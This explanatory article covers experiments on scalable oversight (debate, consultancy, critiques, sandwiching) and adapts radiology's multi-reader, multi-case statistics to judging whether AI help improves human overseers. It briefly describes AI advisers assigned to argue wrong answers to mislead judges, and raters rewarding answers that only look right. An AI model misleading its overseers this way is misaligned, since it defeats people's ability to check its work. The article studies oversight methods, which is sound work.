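# Measuring whether AI assistance improves human overseers' judgments: what radiology's multi-reader, multi-case methods offer

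## Why the choice of judges and cases decides what an oversight experiment shows

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. It matters because developers train and test AI partly on people's ratings of its outputs, and those ratings shape what the system learns to produce. When an output is too long or too technical to check, raters may reward answers that only look right. Researchers have proposed various ways of using AI to help the raters. They test these proposals in experiments, usually by having people judge a set of answers with and without help and counting how often their judgments are correct.

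The count comes from particular people judging particular answers, and different people or answers could have given a different result. Radiology has long had the same problem. Since the 1990s, researchers there have compared ways of reading scans using multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) studies, in which several doctors each read many scans under two or more conditions. They have analyzed the results with statistical methods that treat both the doctors and the scans as samples.

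### The main forms of assistance

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides between them. The original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), rested on a theoretical model in which judges have limited ability but make no errors, and it left open whether debate would work with real people.

In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it as a baseline for debate. They gave the adviser the wrong answer to defend half the time, to imitate the worst case of ordinary training on human ratings. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), an everyday user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

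A critique is a written comment that points out a flaw in an answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example based on a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting is a video game, as the story's closing words ("Minecraft Steve") show. The hope is that checking a flaw that has been pointed out is easier than finding it.

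Assisted review is a broader term for AI help with checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) call it rater assistance in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They showed people various combinations of search results, quoted evidence, and the AI's own reasoning and verdict on a factual claim.

Experiments on debate have given mixed results. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate beats consultancy when the debaters can read a text hidden from the judge, but without such a text it does not consistently beat having the judge just answer the question.

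### Sandwiching

To score the judges, an experimenter has to know the right answers, but the judges must not be able to work them out alone. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this, which she called "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which the AI model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. For example, lay people might try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. Doctors would then mark the advice.

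Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version, with answer keys in place of the experts. Their judges chatted with a language model while answering 100 multiple-choice questions. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other answered questions about short stories, with five minutes for each, too little to read the whole story. On the exam questions, the judges averaged 57% alone and 75% with the model. On the stories, they averaged 49% alone and 77% with the model. The model by itself, with the best prompting, reached 66% on the exam questions and 67% on the stories. Published estimates for human experts are 90% and 94%, respectively.

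The choice of judges is part of the method in sandwiching, since the experiment only works if the judges do badly alone. Researchers can recruit people who lack the relevant knowledge, or they can withhold time or information from the judges. Bowman and colleagues limited the reading time, and Michael and colleagues showed the judge only short quotations from the story, which the debaters chose.

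### Better than what?

An experiment on whether assistance helps needs to specify whether the assisted judge is compared with the same judge working alone, the AI working alone, or a judge working under another protocol, because the answers often differ.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 on Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences in standard deviations, but fell short of whichever was better alone by 0.23. They describe one research group that changed only the task, keeping the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy. In telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the 73% the AI scored by itself. On bird photographs, people scored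 81% alone and the AI again scored 73%, but together they scored 90%.

The averages also depend on how researchers designed their experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the pooled experiments and found only 10 with any condition in which participants learned the right answer as they went along. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better with such feedback, by 0.34 on the same scale, but the 95% credible interval was −0.01 to 0.69 and no study had varied feedback experimentally.

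An oversight experiment can hardly do without the comparison with the AI alone, because a judge who agrees with everything a mostly correct model says will score as well as the model and catch none of its errors. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested all three comparisons in one experiment. Judges' scores rose from 55% to 71% after they talked with a model, but the model alone scored 75%, and showing judges arguments for both answers beforehand produced no detectable overall gain. In consultancy with an adviser who is wrong half the time, a judge who always agrees scores only 50%, so a protocol can beat consultancy and still do worse than trusting a model that is usually right.

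### Scoring a judge

A judge is the person (or model) who gives the verdict, and a case is one item the judge assesses, such as a scan, a question or a piece of code. A condition is the way the judge works, for example alone or with a critique. If Ana looks for a bug in program 7 using an AI critique, Ana is the judge, program 7 is the case and "with a critique" is the condition. The figure of merit is the number that sums up a judge's performance in one condition. The simplest is percent correct. If Ana judges 20 programs with critiques and is right about 15, her figure of merit in that condition is 75%.

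Percent correct doesn't reflect how sure a reviewer is, and it depends on how readily she reports a bug. Radiology studies often collect confidence ratings instead. Suppose Ana rates six programs from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to contain a bug. She gives 90, 70 and 40 to the three that have bugs, and 60, 30 and 10 to the three clean ones. With a cut-off of 65, she catches two bugs and raises no false alarms. Lowering the cut-off to 50 adds one false alarm, and lowering it further to 35 catches the third bug without adding another. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of bugs she catches against the share of clean programs she wrongly flags, for every possible cut-off.

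The area under this curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here, a program with a bug) gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one. Ana's ratings allow nine such pairs. She orders all of them correctly except the buggy program she rated 40 and the clean one she rated 60, so her AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering gives 1. Unlike her AUC, her percent correct depends on the cut-off. It is 67% with the cut-off at 50 and 83% with it at 35 or 65, though her opinion of the programs is the same. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* that AUC also does not depend on how common positive cases are, so a study can include more diseased patients than a clinic would normally see.

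### Judges and cases as samples

Statisticians call a variable such as "judge" or "condition" a factor, and its individual values (for judge, Ana or Ben) levels. A factor is random if its levels in the study are a sample from a larger population that the researchers want to draw conclusions about. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* applies this definition both to the people in reasoning experiments and to the problems they solve. A factor is fixed if the conclusion covers only the levels in the study. Condition is normally fixed, because someone comparing debate with consultancy wants to know about those two protocols. An oversight experiment therefore has two random factors, judges and cases, and one fixed factor, condition, which is the design that *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* analyses.

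Researchers rarely intend to limit their conclusions to the 20 judges they hired, but they can more easily limit them to the ten questions by accident. An analysis that ignores differences between questions in effect treats the questions as fixed. Wolsiefer, writing about implicit measures in psychology, explains that the result then extends to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli. Wells and Windschitl (1999) add that too few stimuli can also keep an experiment from measuring what it is meant to measure. For example, an apparent effect of debate may come from a quirk of the one question people debated.

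Now suppose 20 judges each answer the same 10 questions. The spreadsheet has 200 rows, but the rows are not independent. If question 4 contains a trap, most of the judges will fall into it, and the fifteenth wrong answer adds little to the first five. Answers from one judge resemble each other too, since a careful person tends to be careful throughout. The design effect gives the size of the loss:

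design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of answers in each cluster (a group of answers with something in common). The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), measures how much two answers from the same cluster resemble each other. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different clusters, and 1 if they are always identical. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would estimate the average equally precisely.

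If the questions are the clusters, *m* = 20. With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 200 answers give about as much information as 42 independent ones. If the judges got 70% right, the 95% margin of error is about ±14 percentage points, compared with about ±6 for the naive calculation.

Hiring more judges barely increases the effective sample. With 200 judges, the 2,000 answers are worth 49 independent ones, and with ten questions the effective sample cannot exceed 10/0.2 = 50, however many judges there are. Answers also cluster by judge. If two answers by the same judge have a correlation of 0.05, and the effects of judge and question are additive, the design effect with 20 judges grows by 9 × 0.05 to 5.25, and the effective sample falls to 38.

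Published work does not always account for this. Michael and colleagues note that their tests assume that debates are independent even though stories and questions recur, and they offer robustness checks in support. Vaccaro and colleagues weighted experiments only by the variation between participants, although some experiments measured accuracy on 500 images and others on 15.

### One odd question, one able judge

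These figures describe accuracy in a single condition. When the same questions appear in both conditions, their general difficulty largely cancels out of the comparison, but variation in how much the assistance helps does not. The assistance can help more on some cases than on others (case-by-condition variance) and can help some judges more than others (judge-by-condition variance). In a small sample, either kind of variation can produce an apparent benefit.

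In an invented experiment, 20 judges answer five questions alone and another 20 answer the same five with an AI critique. Question 5 has misleading wording, which the critique happens to point out.

| Question | Correct alone (of 20) | Correct with critique (of 20) | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 | +5 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | −5 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | −5 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | −5 |
| 5 (misleading) | 2 | 18 | +80 |
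| All five | 54 of 100 | 68 of 100 | +14 |

A standard test that treats all 200 answers as independent gives *p* = 0.04, which most journals would accept as significant. If critiques made no difference, a gap this large would turn up about one time in 25. Yet on the first four questions the judges did slightly worse with critiques, 62.5% against 65%. Treating the five per-question changes as the sample instead gives an average gain of 14 points with a standard error of about 17, which is no real evidence that critiques help on questions in general. Simply deleting question 5 would be wrong, since critiques may well be good at exposing traps. But one trap is not enough to learn how common traps are or whether a critique would expose the next one.

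A single judge can have the same effect. Suppose five judges work alone and get 11, 10, 12, 10 and 11 questions right out of 20, while five others with critiques get 11, 12, 11, 10 and 20. The groups score 54% and 64%, but the assisted group scores 55% without its last judge, who may have done well just from knowing the subject.

Bowman and colleagues had two judges like this. They hired five judges for each task, and one in each group did far better than the rest without help (84% against 57% on the exam questions, and 89% against 49% on the stories). They excluded both, reasoning that sandwiching needs judges who lack something the model can supply, and acknowledged that this makes failures of assistance harder to see. If these two had scored the same with the model as without it, including them would have cut the average gain from 18 points to about 15 on the exam questions and from 28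 to about 23 on the stories. The gains would still have been large, but five judges are too few to show how common such people are. The assisted and unassisted questions were also different samples of 100, so some of the gain could come from the assisted set being easier.

### Why radiologists met the problem early

Two doctors can disagree about the same scan, and a tumour that is plain in one patient may be almost invisible in another. A new scanner can therefore seem better than an old one because of which doctors read the images or which patients were scanned. This matters to regulators because they decide whether a device may be sold for use by doctors and on patients outside the study. Petrick and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration write that the conclusions should ideally extend to both the intended patients and the intended users, and that the analysis should account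 for variation in both. The usual study of an AI aid has doctors read images with and without it, which is very nearly an oversight experiment.

According to the University of Iowa's *Software Background*, the two most common analyses for such studies are the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method (1992) and the Obuchowski-Rockette method (1995). The 1992 paper's title gives its aim as "generalization to the population of readers and patients".

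## How radiology tests a difference between two conditions: the aortic dissection study

In an aortic dissection, the inner wall of the body's main artery tears and blood forces the layers of the wall apart. In 1993, Carolyn Van Dyke and colleagues compared two kinds of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for detecting dissections. Spin-echo MRI produces still images, while cine MRI plays images in sequence like a film. Five radiologists read both kinds of scan for the same 114 patients, 45 with a dissection and 69 without. Statisticians have used the data to illustrate their methods ever since.

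Radiology papers call the judges readers and the conditions tests or modalities. In this study the readers worked independently and rated each patient from 1 (definitely no dissection) to 5 (definitely a dissection). They sometimes disagreed sharply. *MRMCaov* (Smith, Hillis and Pesce, 2023), a guide to free software for such studies, lists the first few ratings. For the second patient, who had no dissection, the fourth reader gave a 1 and the fifth gave a 5 on the cine images, but both gave a 2 on the spin-echo images.

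Each reader's ratings in each condition yield one AUC, so the study produces ten:

| Reader | Cine MRI | Spin-echo MRI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.920 | 0.948 | +0.028 |
| 2 | 0.859 | 0.905 | +0.047 |
| 3 | 0.904 | 0.922 | +0.018 |
| 4 | 0.973 | 0.999 | +0.026 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.930 | +0.100 |
| Mean | 0.897 | 0.941 | +0.044 |

All five readers did better with spin-echo MRI. However, *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) reports that the average difference just misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.0517) when the analysis treats both readers and patients as samples. The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods calculate this *p*-value differently but get the same result.

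### Giving every case its own number: the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method

Ten AUCs show how much the readers differ, but not how much the results would change with other patients. *Chapter 16 DBM method background*, by the medical physicist Dev Chakraborty, describes how researchers tried to estimate this in the 1980s. They split the patients into a few small groups to see how much the AUC varied between them, and had readers read scans a second time to see how consistent each reader was. This took a lot of work and gave inaccurate estimates. Chakraborty and his colleagues once got negative variances from it, which are impossible.

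The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz (DBM) method gets around the shortage of numbers with the jackknife, a technique that recomputes a result leaving out one observation at a time. For each reader and condition, it turns the effect of leaving out a case into a number for that case, called a pseudovalue:

pseudovalue = *K* × (AUC with all cases) − (*K* − 1) × (AUC without this case)

Here *K* is the number of cases. Ana, the invented code reviewer, makes a convenient small example. She rated three programs with bugs 90, 70 and 40, and three clean ones 60, 30 and 10, for an AUC of 8/9. Without the buggy program she rated 40, both remaining buggy programs outrank all the clean ones, so the AUC is 1. The pseudovalue for that program is

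6 × 8/9 − 5 × 1 = 0.33

Without the buggy program she rated 90, she orders five of the six remaining pairs correctly, so the AUC is 5/6 and the pseudovalue is

6 × 8/9 − 5 × 5/6 = 1.17

The program that lowered her AUC gets the lower pseudovalue. The clean program she rated 60 also gets 0.33, because her one mistake involved both programs. The remaining three programs each get 1.17. The average of all six pseudovalues is 0.89, which equals her AUC.

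A program's pseudovalue reflects how well she judged that program, but it isn't the probability that she was right about it, since a probability can't be 1.17. Each program with a pseudovalue of 0.33 appears in three pairs, of which she ordered two correctly. Each program with 1.17 also appears in three pairs, all of which she ordered correctly. If the figure of merit were percent correct, the formula would return 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one.

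In the Van Dyke study, five readers, two conditions and 114 patients yield 1,140 pseudovalues. The DBM method then runs an analysis of variance on them, which splits the variation in a set of numbers among its possible sources. The model is:

pseudovalue = overall mean + condition + reader + case + condition × reader + condition × case + reader × case + remainder

The reader term is a radiologist's general ability, and the case term is how easy a patient is to diagnose. The reader × case term is any difficulty a particular radiologist has with a particular patient on both kinds of scan. These three terms cancel out of the comparison because every radiologist reads both kinds of scan for every patient.

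The interaction terms that include condition do not cancel in the difference between conditions. Condition × reader covers differences between readers in how much spin-echo MRI helps them, and its variance is the judge-by-condition variance. Condition × case covers differences between patients in how much spin-echo MRI helps, and its variance is the case-by-condition variance. The remainder contains everything specific to one reading of one scan, including the radiologist's own inconsistency. To separate that inconsistency from the rest, the radiologists would have to read the same scans again.

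For each term, the analysis computes a mean square, which measures how widely the relevant averages are spread. Each mean square has a number of degrees of freedom, roughly the amount of independent information behind it. Chakraborty, in *Chapter 17 Significance Testing using the DBM Method*, gives the ones needed for the test:

| Term | Mean square | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | 0.5468 | 1 |
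| Condition × reader | 0.0628 | 4 |
| Condition × case | 0.0998 | 113 |
| Remainder | 0.0400 | 452 |

Even if the two kinds of MRI were equally good, the mean square for condition would not be zero. Chance differences in which readers and patients the study happened to include would still push the two averages apart. The test therefore compares the condition mean square with the size it would have on average from chance alone. The condition × reader mean square contains the noise from readers plus the remainder, and the condition × case mean square contains the noise from cases plus the remainder. Adding them counts the remainder twice, so the formula subtracts it once:

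*F* = 0.5468 / (0.0628 + 0.0998 − 0.0400) = 4.46

With no true difference, *F* would usually be somewhere near 1. The chance of getting 4.46 or more is the *p*-value of 0.0517.

### Working with the ten AUCs: the Obuchowski-Rockette method

The Obuchowski-Rockette (OR) method does without pseudovalues as data and models the AUCs themselves. If *i* stands for the condition and *j* for the reader, the model is:

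AUCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

μ is the overall mean, and τᵢ is the effect of the condition, which the study is designed to measure. Rⱼ is how far a reader's ability lies above or below average, and (τR)ᵢⱼ allows a condition to suit some readers better than others.

The last term, εᵢⱼ, is measurement error. Each reader has a true AUC in each condition, which is the average she would get over many sets of patients. Her AUC in the study differs from this average because of the particular patients she saw, and because she might rate the same scan differently on another day. The variance of this error is 0.00080, so the standard deviation for a single reader's AUC is about 0.028.

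An ordinary analysis of variance would assume that the ten errors are independent. But all ten AUCs come from the same patients, and an unusually easy group would raise all of them. The model handles this with three covariances, which measure how far two errors tend to move together:

| | Which two AUCs | Covariance | As a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cov1 | Same reader, different conditions | 0.000347 | 0.43 |
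| Cov2 | Different readers, same condition | 0.000344 | 0.43 |
| Cov3 | Different readers, different conditions | 0.000239 | 0.30 |

Two conditions are easier to compare when their measurements share the same error. According to Chakraborty, the imaging scientist Robert Wagner used to explain this with two boats side by side on a rough sea. The height of either mast, measured from shore, varies wildly, but the difference between the two heights stays fairly steady because the same wave lifts both boats.

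The gap between Cov2 and Cov3 is the important quantity for the test. Two readers make more similar errors when they read the same kind of scan than when they read different kinds. This happens if some patients' dissections show up better on one kind of scan, whoever reads it, so the gap reflects case-by-condition variance. The gap is large in this study, at 0.13 on the correlation scale. Hillis and Schartz cite 20 analyses from two earlier studies in which it ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. The choice of patients may therefore add more uncertainty here than in other radiology studies.

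To estimate the covariances, the analyst can leave out one patient at a time, recompute all ten AUCs and see how they move together. The test statistic is then:

*F* = MS(T) / [MS(TR) + *J* × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)]

*J* is the number of readers. MS(T) is the mean square for condition, and with two conditions it equals *J*/2 times the squared average difference, or 2.5 × 0.0438² = 0.004796. MS(TR) is the mean square for condition × reader, and it equals half the variance of the five differences in the first table, or 0.000551. The last part of the denominator is 5 × 0.000105 = 0.000525. So:

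*F* = 0.004796 / (0.000551 + 0.000525) = 4.46

The "max" in the formula replaces a negative estimate of Cov2 − Cov3 with zero. Without it, the denominator could become negative.

Turning *F* into a *p*-value requires degrees of freedom for the denominator. Obuchowski and Rockette originally used the number of conditions minus one times the number of readers minus one, which is 4 here and would make *p* about 0.10. Stephen Hillis, a biostatistician at the University of Iowa, later derived a different formula. For two conditions it is:

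degrees of freedom = (*J* − 1) × [denominator of *F* / MS(TR)]² = 4 × (0.001076 / 0.000551)² = 15.3

Only MS(TR) depends on the scatter among the five readers. The other half of the denominator comes from 114 patients, who supply much more information. With 15.3 degrees of freedom, *p* is 0.0517, as in the DBM analysis.

The same quantities give a standard error for the average difference of √(2/5 × 0.001076) = 0.0207 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.00036 to 0.088. Hillis and Schartz recommend reporting this interval as well as whether the test reached significance. If a doctor thought a difference of 0.08 would matter to patients, she could not tell from this study whether the true difference is that large or too small to matter.

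The model also estimates how much the benefit of spin-echo MRI varies between readers. The estimated variance of (τR)ᵢⱼ is 0.00020, which is half the variance of readers' true gains. If the average gain is really 0.044, about 95% of similar radiologists would gain between 0.005 and 0.083, so nearly all would benefit, though some hardly at all. This estimate of spread is very rough because it comes from only five readers.

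### Three populations, three *p*-values

Both methods can also treat the readers or the patients as fixed. With readers fixed, a true difference would mean that these five radiologists do better on average with one kind of scan, over all the patients they might see. Variation between readers no longer adds uncertainty, and the OR statistic becomes:

χ² = MS(T) / [Var − Cov1 + (*J* − 1) × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)] = 0.004796 / 0.000876 = 5.48

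Var is the error variance. The DBM version divides the mean square for condition by the mean square for condition × case, which also gives 5.48. It uses 113 degrees of freedom, whereas OR uses the chi-squared distribution, so its *p*-value is slightly higher, about 0.021 compared with 0.019.

If the cases are treated as fixed, a true difference means that radiologists in general do better with one kind of scan on these 114 patients. Both methods then reduce to MS(T) / MS(TR) = 8.70, with 4 degrees of freedom, which is the same as an ordinary paired *t*-test on the five differences.

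Chakraborty, in *Chapter 21 Obuchowski Rockette Applications*, analyzes the data in all three ways. With readers fixed and with patients fixed, Smith and colleagues get identical results from a separate software package:

| Treated as a sample | Conclusion covers | Standard error | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers and patients | Similar readers, similar patients | 0.0207 | −0.0004 to 0.0880 | 0.0517 |
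| Patients only | These five readers, similar patients | 0.0187 | 0.0071 to 0.0805 | 0.0193 |
| Readers only | Similar readers, these 114 patients | 0.0148 | 0.0026 to 0.0850 | 0.0420 |

The average difference is 0.044 in every row, but the rows differ in how much uncertainty the analysis has to allow for. The broadest claim, which covers all similar readers and patients, just misses statistical significance at the 5% level, while both narrower claims reach it.

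The standard error is smallest with cases fixed, but the *p*-value is smallest with readers fixed. This is because the cases-fixed analysis uses only five differences, one per reader, so the analyst multiplies the standard error by 2.78 to get a 95% interval, compared with 1.96 when readers are fixed.

The fifth reader strongly influences these results, with a gain of 0.100 that is more than twice anyone else's and the only one significant on its own (*p* = 0.023). Chakraborty attributes the significant result in the fixed-reader analysis to this reader. When readers are treated as a sample, however, an outlier also makes readers look more variable, which weakens the evidence. Without the fifth reader, the average gain drops from 0.044 to 0.030, but the paired *t*-test gives a stronger result than with all five (*p* = 0.016) because the other four readers' gains are so similar.

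It would be a mistake to give much weight to the 5% threshold here, because the lower ends of the first and third intervals are only 0.003 apart, which is too little to justify choosing a different scanner. Running all three analyses and reporting whichever one reaches significance would be a worse mistake. Hillis and Schartz ask researchers to state which populations their conclusions cover and why they chose their analysis, and complain that many papers leave this out. They advise using at least four readers for any claim about readers in general, and treating readers as fixed when there are fewer. They see a use for treating cases as fixed when a study cannot support the broader claim and is more concerned with readers than patients, for example when comparing trainees with qualified radiologists.

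### How the two methods became one

The agreement between the two *F* values is no accident. Dividing the DBM mean squares by the number of patients gives the quantities in the OR formula:

- Condition: 0.5468 / 114 = 0.004796, which is MS(T).
- Condition × reader: 0.0628 / 114 = 0.000551, which is MS(TR).
- Condition × case minus the remainder: (0.0998 − 0.0400) / 114 = 0.000525, which is 5 × (Cov2 − Cov3).

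According to Hillis and Schartz, the two methods are equivalent if every reader reads every case in every condition, both methods estimate the AUC in the same way and use the same degrees of freedom, and OR uses the jackknife to estimate its error variance and covariances. OR is more general, since it can estimate the covariances in other ways and handle other study layouts.

This equivalence helped to answer an old objection to DBM. A standard analysis of variance assumes that its data are independent observations, but pseudovalues are not observations, and each one depends on the ratings of all the other cases. In *Chapter 20 Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, Chakraborty considers the criticism justified and reports Hillis's view that the method "works" but lacks firm statistical foundations. Chakraborty adds, in partial defence, that if the AUC is calculated directly from the ratings,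 as it is for Ana, each pseudovalue does measure how well the reader handled one case. He does not think this defence extends to other figures of merit. The OR model does not assume that pseudovalues are independent, so it provides a sounder justification for the same test.

Hillis and his colleagues also corrected several faults in the original DBM procedure, which Hillis and Berbaum summarize. When researchers fit a smooth ROC curve to the ratings instead of using them directly, the average of the pseudovalues can differ from the reader's AUC and even lie outside the range of possible values. The correction for this fault shifts all the pseudovalues by the same amount so that their average equals the AUC.

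The original procedure had another fault: it dropped terms from the model depending on the data. It had four versions of the *F* test, and the signs of two estimated variances determined which one applied. Hillis replaced them with a single formula that sets a negative case contribution to zero, as the "max" does in OR. He also applied his new degrees of freedom to DBM, because the old ones occasionally produced extremely wide confidence intervals. This last change makes little difference for the Van Dyke data, where the old formula gives 14.0 degrees of freedom and the new one gives 15.3.

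The University of Iowa laboratory that distributes software for both methods recommends OR, because its model describes the AUCs that researchers report and its variances are easier to interpret. Researchers still use DBM, for example in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, which tested an AI aid.

### How well the methods perform

The main way to check a significance test is to simulate many studies in which the two conditions are equally good. A test at the 5% level should find a false difference in about 5% of them. If it finds more, it is unreliable, and if it finds far fewer, it will also miss real differences.

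The original OR method failed this check badly. Chakraborty ran it on 2,000 simulated studies with no true difference, and it found a difference in none of them, when it should have falsely found one in about 100. He told Hillis, who suggested the new degrees of freedom, and the false-positive rate rose to 5%. The original DBM method was also too cautious, though less so. In *Monte Carlo validation of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method using normalized pseudovalues*, Hillis found that correcting both the pseudovalues and the way the method drops terms worked better than either correction alone. With both corrections, the false-positive rate averaged 4.3% for fitted ROC curves and ratings on a scale.

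*Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (Hillis, 2023) tested the corrected OR method with three, five or ten readers and 50 or 100 cases. The false-positive rate averaged 5.0% and ranged from 4.1% to 6.4% across combinations of reader count, case count and simulation type. The highest rates occurred with three readers.

Hillis also simulated two identical conditions. Cov2 and Cov3 are then truly equal, so the estimate of their difference is negative about half the time. Without the "max" in the formula, up to 10.4% of the simulated studies produced a negative variance for the difference between conditions, which makes the test impossible. This problem was most common with few readers and few cases, and it could easily occur in an oversight experiment that compares two nearly identical kinds of assistance.

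All these simulations generate ratings with a model that Roe and Metz published in 1997, or with later versions of it. Chakraborty points out that the model's settings come from the imaging technology of the time, and that it omits lesions that are invisible on a scan. The original version also assumes that ratings vary equally for healthy and diseased patients, which is rarely true, although Hillis has since extended the model to allow for the difference. Good results in simulation therefore show that the mathematics works on data of this kind, but they are weaker evidence that it works on judgments from people who debate, chat with an AI model or read critiques.

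In *Recent Developments in the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz Procedure for Multireader ROC Study Analysis*, Hillis, Berbaum and Metz (2008) compared the original and corrected DBM methods on real data from two studies and got more significant results with the corrected one. Other researchers applied five multi-reader methods to three published studies. DBM and OR led to roughly the same conclusions about readers and patients in general, but the results changed considerably depending on whether the analysts used the ratings directly or fitted smooth ROC curves.

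The Van Dyke data show how large that effect can be. *p* stayed at 0.051 when Smith and colleagues tried two other ways of estimating the covariances. When they fitted smooth curves based on normal distributions, the average difference barely changed, from 0.044 to 0.041, but *p* rose to 0.13. One of the ten fits also failed, because the fourth reader's spin-echo ratings separated patients with dissection from those without almost perfectly.

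They then counted a rating of 3 or more as a diagnosis of dissection and compared sensitivity, the share of actual dissections that the readers caught. It rose from 82% with cine to 92% with spin-echo (*p* = 0.020). Sensitivity doesn't count false alarms, so readers can raise it just by diagnosing dissection more often. With readers and patients both treated as samples throughout, the *p*-value ranged from 0.02 to 0.13 depending on the figure of merit, a wider range than the choice of population produced. Researchers therefore need to choose both the figure of merit and the population before they see the results.

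### What the methods assume

The OR model and the usual test rest on several assumptions, which also apply to the equivalent DBM analysis:

1. *Equal variances and covariances.* The model has one error variance for all readers and conditions, and one value each for Cov1, Cov2 and Cov3. The Van Dyke data do not fit this well. The estimated error variance is 0.00015 for the fourth reader and 0.00121 for the fifth, eight times as much. The test for the average difference uses only averages of these quantities, so it can tolerate some inequality. A prediction for an individual reader is less safe.

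2. *Normally distributed reader effects.* Both readers' general ability and the amount they gain from a condition follow a bell curve, and the readers in the study are a random draw from it. Five readers are too few to check this. It also cannot be exactly true near the top of the scale, since a reader with an AUC of 0.97 has little room to improve.

3. *Exchangeable cases.* The patients are independent draws from the population of interest, so that any patient with a dissection could have taken the place of any other, and likewise for those without. Ten scans of one person would not count as ten cases. Readers also need to be independent draws. Chakraborty warns that radiologists at one hospital tend to read alike and that its patients resemble each other, so a study at a single hospital can produce *p*-values that are too low for a claim about hospitals in general.

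4. *Stable, independent readings.* A reader's rating of a scan does not depend on what other readers think, on the scans she has read before, or on having seen the same patient in the other condition. If she improves during the study or remembers a patient, part of the measured difference may come from the order in which she read the scans.

5. *Known truth.* Each patient either has a dissection or does not, and the researchers know which. The model has no term for mistakes in the answer key. If some patients have the wrong diagnosis on file, every AUC changes, and the confidence interval makes no allowance for it.

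## How many readers and cases: sample sizes and study layouts in radiology

The aortic dissection study came close enough to significance that a researcher might well want to repeat it with more readers or patients. How many depends on the desired power, the chance of a significant result if there is a true difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Hillis and Schartz use the dissection study as a pilot, a small study that supplies estimates for planning a larger one, and calculate how many readers and patients are needed to detect a difference in AUC of 0.05. By their formula, another study with five readers and 114 patients would have only about 60% power.

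### What affects power

If the two conditions really differ, the *F* statistic tends to be larger than chance alone would make it. The noncentrality parameter, λ (lambda), measures how much larger, and *F* averages very roughly 1 + λ. With readers and cases both random:

λ = (*J* × *d*² / 2) / [σ² + (*K*₀ / *K*) × (Var − Cov1 + (*J* − 1) × (Cov2 − Cov3))]

*J* is the number of readers, *K* is the number of cases in the new study and *K*₀ is the number in the pilot. The other terms work as follows:

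- *d* is the true difference between conditions. Because the formula squares it, a difference half as large gives a λ only a quarter as large.
- σ² is the variance of (τR)ᵢⱼ in the Obuchowski-Rockette model, which reflects how much readers differ in what they gain. Adding cases does not reduce it.
- Var − Cov1 is the noise in one reader's comparison of the two conditions. It shrinks as cases increase, and it is smaller when a reader's errors in the two conditions are more alike.
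- Cov2 − Cov3 reflects cases that favour one condition whoever reads them. It also shrinks as cases increase, but the factor *J* − 1 means that adding readers does not average it away. A negative estimate again counts as zero.

Readers' general ability and the general difficulty of the cases do not appear, because they cancel out of the difference.

With seven readers and 148 cases, the top of the formula is 7 × 0.05² / 2 = 0.00875. The bottom is 0.00020 + (114/148) × (0.00080 − 0.00035 + 6 × 0.000105) = 0.00104, so λ is 8.4. *F* must exceed 4.18 to be significant, which happens 80% of the time with this λ.

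Choosing *d* is partly a judgment about how large a difference matters. Chakraborty's example in *Chapter 11 Sample size estimation* uses the difference observed in the pilot, 0.044. Hillis and Schartz prefer the smallest difference that would matter to patients, because a study sized to detect the pilot's difference has too little power to detect a smaller one. If a difference of 0.03 mattered, a study with five readers like those in the dissection study could not reach 80% power with any number of cases.

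### Why readers cannot replace cases

Several combinations of readers and cases give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05:

| Readers | Cases | Readings per reader | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None up to 2,000 | – | – |
| 5 | 213 | 426 | 2,130 |
| 6 | 170 | 340 | 2,040 |
| 7 | 148 | 296 | 2,072 |
| 8 | 134 | 268 | 2,144 |

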